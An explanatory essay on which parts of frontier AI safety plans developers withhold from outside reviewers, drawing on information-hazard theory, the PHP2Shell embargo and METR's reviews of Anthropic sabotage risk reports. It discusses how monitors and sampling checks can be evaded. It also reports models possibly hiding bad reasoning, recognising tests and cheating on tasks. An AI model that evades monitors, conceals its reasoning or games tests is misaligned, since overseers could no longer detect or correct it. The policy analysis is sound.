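# Deciding Which AI Safety Plans Are Too Sensitive for Outside Review

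## What safety plans contain and who can review them

A safety plan is any document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as a biological attack that a chatbot helped to prepare, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system that works against the people running it. Published plans include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a risk report, a developer uses evidence to argue how large the risk from particular models is now. Anthropic published one in August 2026.

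The company that writes a safety plan usually also profits from the models, which is one reason to want other people to check it. Outside experts can find mistakes only in what they can read, and some of what they would need to read could help a thief, a terrorist or a competitor. Developers have mostly responded by publishing part of a plan, showing more to a few chosen readers and keeping the rest private.

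### The parts of a plan

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. All twelve frameworks include safeguards against misuse. Eleven include protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run). Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The examples below come from the policies METR quotes and from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

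| Part | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | To fix in advance the level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection | Anthropic: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons |
| Test results | To show which thresholds a model has reached | OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract |
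| Safeguards | To keep users away from dangerous abilities | Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers |
| Security measures | To stop thieves from copying the weights | Microsoft lists encryption of the weights among its measures for high-risk models |
| Monitoring | To notice misuse, or misbehaviour by the model itself | Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs |
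| Incident response | To settle beforehand who does what when something goes wrong | Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for exercises on stolen weights and on severe jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) |
| Argument that the risk is acceptable | To connect everything above to a decision | Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case before it releases a model that has reached a threshold |

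Many of the weapons thresholds depend on uplift, the ability to do harm that a person gains from a piece of information beyond what they could get elsewhere. Companies measure it against different baselines. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, while OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A chatbot that recites a textbook page gives no uplift by Amazon's measure. Developers usually use the idea for a model's answers, but it applies equally well to a paragraph in a safety plan.

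Reviewers care most about the last row of the table, the safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

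The need for secrecy depends partly on which argument the developer makes. A claim that the model is incapable of causing harm relies on test results. Once a model does well on tests of dangerous capabilities, the developer has to rely on safeguards and monitoring, which attackers would very much like to read about. Anthropic expects this shift, and writes in its policy that a developer's case against sabotage by AI systems may at first rely heavily on the limits of what the models can do, but will later need measures such as internal restrictions, code review and monitoring. The pressure to withhold details of these measures will therefore probably grow as the safety argument comes to depend on them more.

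### How a plan differs from a paper or a model

Readers of a safety plan have to judge whether its argument holds, from the choice of thresholds to the conclusion that the remaining risk is tolerable. They can't test the plan by running it, as they could with a published machine-learning method or downloaded model weights. If one step of the argument is missing, they may be unable to judge the rest.

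Publishing a plan can also weaken the measures it describes. On its policy history page, Anthropic (2026) lists security measures that it planned in October 2024. They include decoys, such as fake model weights, that would reveal an intruder. Attackers learn little from knowing that decoys exist, but the decoys would be worthless if attackers knew which files were fake. Anthropic says it kept the description high-level to avoid compromising its defences. Publishing test questions can similarly undermine a test, because a developer can train a model on them, knowingly or not, and a good score then means little.

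The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this sort of problem in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The location of the fake weights is an example. Accuracy matters because the more accurately a developer describes a safeguard, the more an attacker can do with the description. But the definition sets no minimum size for the risk, so calling a passage an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should withhold it.

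### Who the reviewers are

Outside review is critical examination of a safety plan by people the developer does not employ. It needs no invitation. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, got 34%, the worst 8%, and the median was 18%. Part of the trouble was wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", so an outsider could not tell afterwards whether they had kept a commitment. (The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.)

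The general public and academic researchers normally work from published text. Academics have expertise, and most have no stake in a quick release, but they know far less than company staff about how the models are made and tested.

Specialist evaluators can see more. Some work for a fee. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Others rely on grants and donations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about both the field's independence and the state of the science.

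An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such a person could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff directly, which earlier evaluators could not do.

Governments also read developers' safety reports. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send reports to the European Commission's AI Office. National institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute have technical staff who can test models themselves.

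Engineers at rival developers who have built monitoring systems are among the people best able to spot a flaw in one, but they are also among those who could make the most use of a competitor's training secrets.

A reader's access level is how much of a plan they see and under what conditions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff read a private version of the August 2026 report, while the public had a version with redactions. A redaction is the removal of a passage from a version of a document that some readers see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered an earlier risk report, and its reviewers had five passages that were missing from the public text.

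Many redactions hardly matter, but a redaction is material if the removed content would change how well a reader can judge the document's conclusions. For example, before METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to tell readers about the removal.

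*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review outright or cut any part of it, and that it cut nothing. Anthropic had this power because it held a right of pre-publication review, the examination of a text before release to decide what its author must leave out. In that case the developer examined the evaluator's text, but an outside board could examine a developer's plan in the same way.

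### From GPT-2 to embedded evaluators

AI researchers' first public argument about withholding work was over a model rather than a safety plan. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news article. Machine learning researchers customarily shared such work, but OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It released only a small version with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and key elements of the data.

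*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that some observers praised OpenAI's caution in withholding the full GPT-2 model, while others accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". A programmer, Connor Leahy, replicated the largest version on his own and then decided not to release it, which shows both how little the secrecy protected and how much OpenAI's example had influenced people. In May, OpenAI released a larger model and offered the two largest to partners working on defences against misuse. That offer is an early case of structured access, in which chosen people get controlled use of sensitive material that is neither published nor kept wholly secret. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

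In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) traced the disagreement to differing beliefs about the risks of releasing and of withholding research, whether withholding works if others will soon build the same thing, and whether the field will need the habit of withholding for more dangerous systems later. They also pointed out that authors can vary what they release, when, and to whom. Biologists had already faced this problem with what they call dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research that someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. For example, before publication, an expert board reviewed the 2011 experiments that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets.

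In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy, a type of safety plan. Anthropic published its own the same month and was the first company to do so, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar safety frameworks, and four more did so later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. California's SB 53 builds on these frameworks by requiring large developers to publish one and allowing fines of up to $1 million for violating their own framework.

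These frameworks described what a company intended to do. Risk reports added a claim about present danger that outsiders could test. METR's publication list dates its first review of such a report, Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by AI models, to 28 October 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic made risk reports a standing part of its policy and said it aimed to have outsiders review them. GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed the change but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. That same month METR began the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

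In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, leaders of frontier companies called for slower development and promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. A METR team started work inside Anthropic in October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

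### Why people disagree about publishing plans

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so a company's or evaluator's verdict is worth little unless others can see the evidence. Scientists outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than company staff from faster development, so they would likely strike a different balance between speed and safety. Companies would also benefit from openness, because it is legally and socially difficult for competitors to share information privately. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that company researchers already study one another's public reports but rarely find enough detail to copy a safety measure. Published evidence also lets readers catch an evaluator who has been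 too friendly to a company.

Developers have serious reasons to limit what they disclose. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. METR called for more transparency in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), but acknowledged that transparency sometimes trades off against security. Sharing a plan privately with a reviewer also carries some risk. Attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Crootof also observes that a developer can later publish information it has withheld, but cannot undo publication.

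That last argument is weaker for a safety plan than it was for GPT-2, because withholding a plan can also do permanent damage. If the plan contains an error that a reader would have caught, the developer could rely on the plan and release a dangerous model.

An organisation can also overstate a danger to justify secrecy that happens to suit it, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. In frontier AI, commercial and safety motives are hard to separate. Anthropic told METR that its cuts removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Avoiding that has a commercial benefit, and also a safety benefit for anyone who thinks the race itself is dangerous. Crootof argues that developers should at least be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding information, so that others can judge their reasons.

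Advocates of openness also withhold some material. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. METR attached an appendix on its methods to its August 2026 report about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but did not publish the prompts or code it used.

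## Sorting a plan's passages and estimating the harm of disclosure

METR published the methods behind its incident report but withheld the prompts and code. A developer can divide a safety plan in the same way, withholding a dangerous paragraph without also hiding the thresholds, the rules for approving a release and most of the argument, which few people could misuse.

### One passage at a time

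A passage can be as short as a single number. Suppose the monitoring section of a plan makes four statements:

- An AI model reads every conversation and flags those that seem to be about biological weapons.
- In a test, the monitor caught 470 of 500 simulated attempts to get help with such a weapon.
- Nearly all of the 30 attempts it missed split the request across several languages.
- A member of staff reads each flagged conversation within a day.

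An attacker could learn what to do only from the third statement. The developer could publish the other three and add that most of the misses shared a feature, which it will describe after retraining the monitor. Readers need to know that the misses are related, because a monitor that misses 6% of attempts at random is much safer than one that misses the same trick nearly every time. An attacker who finds the trick can keep using it.

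For each passage someone wants to withhold, the developer should write down the reason and then test it. If there are two reasons, it helps to record both, since one may stop applying before the other.

| Reason for withholding | Question that tests it | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Would the passage help someone do serious harm, beyond what they could already find? | A great deal, if the harm is severe |
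| Weakening of security or safeguards | Could an attacker who had read the passage get past a measure that would otherwise have stopped them? | A great deal, until the developer changes the measure |
| Speeding up rivals | Could a rival build more dangerous models sooner after reading it, and would that make a catastrophe more likely? | Only as far as the answer to both halves is yes |
| Trade secrets | Would a competitor profit from the passage at the developer's expense? | Enough to keep it from competitors, but not from a reviewer bound to confidentiality |
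| Privacy or contract | Does the passage identify a person, or does an agreement forbid its release? | Enough to remove the name or figure concerned, if consent is not available |
| Embarrassment | Would the developer publish the same passage if the result were flattering? | Nothing |

A developer may want to withhold a passage out of embarrassment, fearing that a bad test result will alarm investors, that critics will quote a clumsy sentence, or that a precise promise will make it obvious when the developer breaks it. Reviewers should see all such passages. Few people will admit that embarrassment is their reason, so the test is how the developer treats good news of the same kind. If last year's plan reported that the monitor caught 99% of attempts, and this year's leaves out a figure of 80%, the developer will have trouble arguing that it withheld the figure to avoid helping attackers.

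The company also shouldn't withhold a passage because competitors publish less or because it has always kept such material confidential. That practice may have continued only because nobody questioned it.

The third and fourth rows of the table often apply to the same passage, such as a description of a cheaper way to train a model. A developer that says disclosing the passage would speed up a dangerous race should be able to explain how disclosure would lead to harm, and a reviewer should not accept "commercially sensitive" in place of that explanation.

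### Who would gain from reading it

Once there is a legitimate reason to consider withholding a passage, someone has to estimate how much harm disclosing it would do. That depends on who would read it, how much it would add to what they already know, how bad the result could be, and how long the information would stay useful. These factors roughly multiply, so if one is close to zero, the expected harm is small even when the others are large. At this stage, rating each factor as large, small or negligible is enough.

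Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for the first two factors that compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They wrote about AI research papers after the dispute over GPT-2, but most of the considerations they list apply equally well to a paragraph in a safety plan.

Publication gives attackers little if they would have worked out the knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Publication also gives them little if they can't understand the text or lack the money, equipment or skills to use it. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For a passage about growing a pathogen, a state weapons laboratory may be above the zone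 and a teenager with no laboratory below it, while a biology graduate with a grudge could be inside it.

The form of the information affects which readers it helps. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled readers who had almost reached it on their own, while finished code mostly helps people who could not have written it. Chatbots have probably widened this group to include less skilled readers since 2020, because they can explain a hard passage or turn a description into a working program. AI models may also read published plans, in their training data or through web search, including descriptions of how their developers monitor them.

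Shevlane and Dafoe think that authors should decide whether to disclose something by asking which decision they would want the whole field to make. They would leave out two arguments that developers sometimes use to claim that a disclosure adds little: that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and that the existing literature already comes close. If authors relied on these arguments, each could publish a step that looks harmless, and the steps could add up to something that none of them would have published whole.

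Their rule seems right for work that others might publish later, but too strict for facts that anyone can already look up. Withholding a textbook fact would make a developer's plan harder to check without protecting anyone. But a fact should count as available only if the likely attacker could find it and recognise its importance. A safety plan can help an attacker just by pointing to the one paper, out of thousands, that matters.

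Publication helps defenders only if they didn't already know the information, enough of them are willing to work on the problem, a good defence is possible, and they can spread that defence without excessive expense or effort. A warning is most useful when there are many possible weak points and few people know which one is real, and it adds little when everyone can already see the danger.

The severity of the outcome works differently from the other factors. Shevlane and Dafoe note that higher potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure, whether that effect is good or bad. Attackers could do more harm with a passage about a safeguard against biological weapons than with one about a spam filter, but an undetected mistake in that passage could also do more harm. People who argue for secrecy by citing the number of possible deaths have shown that the decision is important, but they still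 have to show that the passage would help attackers more than it would help the people who might correct it.

### Why the habits of software security may not carry over

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. Publication tends to help defenders in these cases because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the hole completely, automatic updates carry it to users, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway.

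Shevlane and Dafoe show that AI researchers adopted both the vocabulary and the conclusions of computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from that field. Its critics drew on the same field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, and one of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code, arguing that attackers would build their own and defenders needed to study the threat.

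In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Learning how to make a virus that has no vaccine does little to help anyone prepare for it, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack.

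Misuse of AI often resembles the problem with the locks, because it exploits habits that people can't easily give up. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor the calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms.

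Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and don't measure how often this happens. They also leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public control over what laboratories do, which could outweigh a loss of security.

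A safety plan falls somewhere between the software flaw and the lock. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can change a filter for every user at once. A published weakness in that filter may not last long, and outsiders who find it help the developer. But once the developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. A trick that works because of how language models learn may also keep working after repeated fixes. So the developer should ask how quickly it could fix each weakness, and for which users.

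The company should also ask whether outsiders could teach it anything. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software with military defences. Programmers who can read a program's code find and repair its flaws, many of which hackers would probably have found anyway. An army that published a map of its land mines would learn almost nothing from readers and would lose the mines' protection. The design of a test for dangerous capabilities is more like the software, because experts often disagree about such tests and can suggest better ones, while a list of accounts that the company is secretly watching is more like the map.

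### Does a good safeguard survive publication?

People who favour openness often cite a maxim from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system but not the key. Armies lose equipment and soldiers talk, so a design that thousands of people use will eventually get out. An army can change a key overnight but may need years to replace a cipher.

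Reviewers can apply the maxim by asking what the developer would do the day after a passage leaked. If it would replace details such as passwords, the names of decoy weight files, or test questions, those details are the key, and the developer can publish the rest of the design. Anthropic did roughly this with its own decoys. If the developer says a leak would be a disaster it couldn't remedy, the reviewer has found a weakness in the plan, because a spy or a disgruntled employee could cause the same disaster even if the developer published nothing.

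The maxim fails for safeguards that have no small part the developer can keep secret and quickly replace, such as a classifier that screens requests. The classifier learned from many examples where to draw the line between harmless and dangerous requests, and that line is both the design and what must stay secret. An attacker with a copy could try millions of wordings in private until one got through. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a related result from the Grover team. When the team used its detector to remove the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detector freely available.

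The maxim is also a poor guide to safeguards known to be imperfect. A modern cipher can be strong enough that an attacker who knows the design still has no practical way to break it, but no AI developer has a monitor that reliable. If a company checks one in twenty of its AI agents' actions, an attacker who knows which ones will be checked can avoid them all, while one who doesn't know risks being caught each time. Over 50 actions, a random 5% check has a 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, chance of missing all of them. The company can publish the rate of checking and keep the selection secret, which is Kerckhoffs's division again. It can't do that with a blind spot, such as a type of action the monitor can't interpret, but keeping the blind spot secret gives some protection while the developer works on a repair.

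The maxim also doesn't apply to a passage that is dangerous in itself. An appendix explaining how a model helped a tester past a difficult step in making a toxin, for example, describes no safeguard that could survive publication. The developer has to judge such a passage by how much it would help someone cause harm and how severe that harm could be, as biologists had to do with the H5N1 experiments.

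Reviewers can therefore use Kerckhoffs's maxim to challenge a claim of secrecy, but they should not treat it as a rule that everything must be public. Under the maxim, the developer must say exactly which part is the key. An adequate answer would be "we withhold the list of phrases that trigger a check, and we change it every month", rather than "we can't discuss our monitoring".

### What rivals learn from each other's plans

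Besides any information it gives attackers, a risk report shows competing developers how capable a company's models are, and some people fear that this makes a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a GovAI paper, examines this fear with a mathematical model in which several actors compete to be first with a powerful technology. Each can improve its chances by spending less effort on safety, but a disaster would hurt all of them. The model assumes that each actor chooses its best course given what it knows and expects the others to do the same. The paper compares what the actors do when capabilities are unknown, when each actor knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's.

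Public knowledge of how far apart the actors are can make them either more or less careful. If the gap is large, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the others have less reason to take risks in a contest they will probably lose. If the gap is small, each may take less care over safety to get ahead.

Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, the GovAI paper's term for how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. In a highly decisive race between two developers, one with a 2% lead almost certainly wins, so even a tiny gain in speed may seem worth a risk. In a less decisive race, the same lead makes its chances only slightly better than even, and cutting corners helps little. An earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) found public information more dangerous than private information, but the GovAI paper finds that this holds only when decisiveness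 is high. As decisiveness falls, public knowledge of capabilities starts to make everyone better off.

A developer that withholds its test results to avoid provoking a race is therefore assuming that its rivals are close behind and that a small lead would settle the outcome. Both may be true in frontier AI. If models do much of the research that produces the next models, a small lead could grow quickly, and METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 dealt with this kind of acceleration. The race argument may therefore be strongest for withholding the evidence about AI research that outsiders most want. But the developer should make the argument openly, because the race model does not support a general rule that capabilities are best kept secret.

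The model also covers only disclosures that reveal a developer is ahead, such as "our models now do a week of research work unaided," and not those that reveal how it got there. A description of the training method gives rivals the means to catch up, so a reviewer has to estimate how much time it would save a competent team.

The paper also finds that in all three situations, the race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's conduct has more effect on the overall risk, relative to the winner's. The paper attributes this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the harm. If the developers in second and third place can also cause a catastrophe, a leader has good reason to let them copy its safeguards. A passage that would help rivals make their models safer without making them more capable should probably not count as "speeding up rivals".

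### How long a secret is worth keeping: the PHP leak

Some passages, such as a method for making a virus deadlier, stay sensitive for decades. Others are sensitive only until a developer fixes a fault, so their secrecy should have an end date. A recent example from software security shows how such temporary secrecy works and how it fails.

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the worse flaw arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run their own code on a server without logging in.

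A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, after an outside audit. Nobody could show a practical attack, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called the delay a structural failure.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The repair then became the PHP security team's top priority, and the final version changed 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). The people who knew about the flaws agreed to stay silent until a set date (an embargo) so that the largest web hosts could install the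 fixes first. The companies wanted the fixes ready at the moment of disclosure because AI models can now quickly turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*).

The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, then leaked two days early. On 20 October their reference numbers began to circulate online. An anonymous forum post disappeared, but other people had already copied it. A screenshot of the attack tool and a short video also leaked, and then the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws were real. The forum user later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP brought the release forward by a day.

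Before that release, the software company Chainguard shipped the fix to its own customers. Releasing a fix can do as much harm as describing the flaw, because an attacker can compare the new code with the old and see what changed. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported the Foundation's complaint. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, judged those reports unconvincing.

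However, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the leak. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, cites a similar finding from Amazon and suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Independent discovery is quite plausible, because two research teams reported the same cause on the same day. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, counterfactual possession was high and rising, so each extra week of secrecy gave less protection.

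The embargo still seems to have been worthwhile. Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking, and credits its absence to the early distribution of fixes and the difficulty of the attack. Attackers still compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Hundreds of websites also went offline on the day of the release, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. An immediate announcement in August would have come before any fix existed, though nobody can know how much worse the damage would have been.

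The ten weeks of secrecy in this case were useful because people spent them on a repair. The team had known of a problem for the previous two years without settling on a solution, and outsiders with a working attack ended the delay. So when a developer says that a passage about a weakness in its safeguards must stay secret until the weakness is fixed, a reviewer should ask who is working on the fix, when they expect to finish, and what will happen if they miss that date.

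The developer should also prepare for an early leak. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice was to switch off a particular setting, which helped only against the less prominent flaw. None of the articles he read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's advisory put first. A developer can publish a short statement within minutes of a leak if it has already prepared one that covers what users should do but not how the attack works.

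The details of a vulnerability remain sensitive after a fix is released. Many servers run old versions of PHP, and their owners have to install the update. In November PHP issued another round of critical fixes, partly because one of its repairs for PHP2Shell had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An AI developer that runs its own models can update them much faster, but it should still test a repair against the original attack before publishing the details. It should then publish them, because other developers may have the same weakness and reviewers will want to know how long it existed and why nobody noticed.

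### Harmless passages in combination

Judging passages one at a time can miss some risks, because passages that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a plan states on page 10 that its monitor flags about 20,000 conversations a day, and on page 30 that 25 staff read them. According to a job advertisement on the company's website, each of them reads about 80 a day. A reader could combine these three figures to work out that staff read about 2,000 a day, so about nine out of ten flagged conversations get no human attention on the day they are flagged.

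Readers can also learn sensitive details by comparing documents. If one version of a plan lists six security measures and the next lists seven, a reader learns what the company lacked last year and may guess what went wrong. A reader who compares a public plan with a regulator's summary or an evaluator's report may find in one document what the developer left out of the other. AI models make these comparisons easy because they can search years of documents for related figures.

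Once the passages are sorted, someone, ideally a person who did not write the plan, should read everything that would remain public, together with what the company has published before, and try to work out what is missing. The plan's writers already know the answers, so they will find it hard to read the text as a stranger would. The reader should start with the few facts that the developer most wants to protect and look for ways to infer each one from the public material.

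A developer could abuse the argument from combination to withhold everything, because almost any sentence could reveal something sensitive when combined with the right other facts. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer to name those other facts and the conclusion they would reveal. In the example above, the developer could easily do so, and removing or rounding one figure might be enough to hide the daily backlog from attackers. But the backlog is also a serious weakness in the safeguard, and a reviewer who never learned of it would think the monitoring was far better than it is.

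## What outside review has caught

If a developer hides a weakness such as that backlog, the harm depends on whether an outside reader would have noticed it and whether the developer would then have acted. The best evidence on both comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because METR recorded which of its complaints led to changes. Medical journals have also planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers missed.

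### A correction that began with a question

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR received a draft on 20 August and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on 28 October.

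METR's staff read the full text and a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic. They also had sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. They then asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a list of assumptions that their judgement would depend on. One was that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability. Another was that METR could see all of the model's written reasoning, with nothing summarised.

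The answers led METR to ask for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how Anthropic had calculated the increase in computing power between models
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it

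The question about written reasoning exposed a mistake. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, which makes innocent-looking reasoning much less reassuring. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An expert with only the draft could not have found this mistake, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

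METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion, significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, and critical if it is likely to change that conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3. The counts show that the report changed a good deal between August and October, but they don't measure how many faults the review fixed. METR cautions that some issues in the final version were not in the earlier one, and that Anthropic also dealt with points METR had raised only in conversation or in other messages.

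Three significant issues remained. METR thought that a model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, and that it might recognise a test and behave well because it was being tested. Anthropic had also not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison another model's training data. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

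METR relied heavily on Anthropic's good faith. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of computing power. It had also planned to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and reviewed a revised version on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major doubts about the evidence.

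One of METR's concerns was about Anthropic's tests for harmful goals. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For example, the model had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's sets of long software tasks.

The other doubt was about how Anthropic had established the limits of the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes a new model's test results, as any careful reader of both documents could have done. Anthropic said in the system card that three of the 16 had at first thought it likely and two had thought it already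 possible. They changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so.

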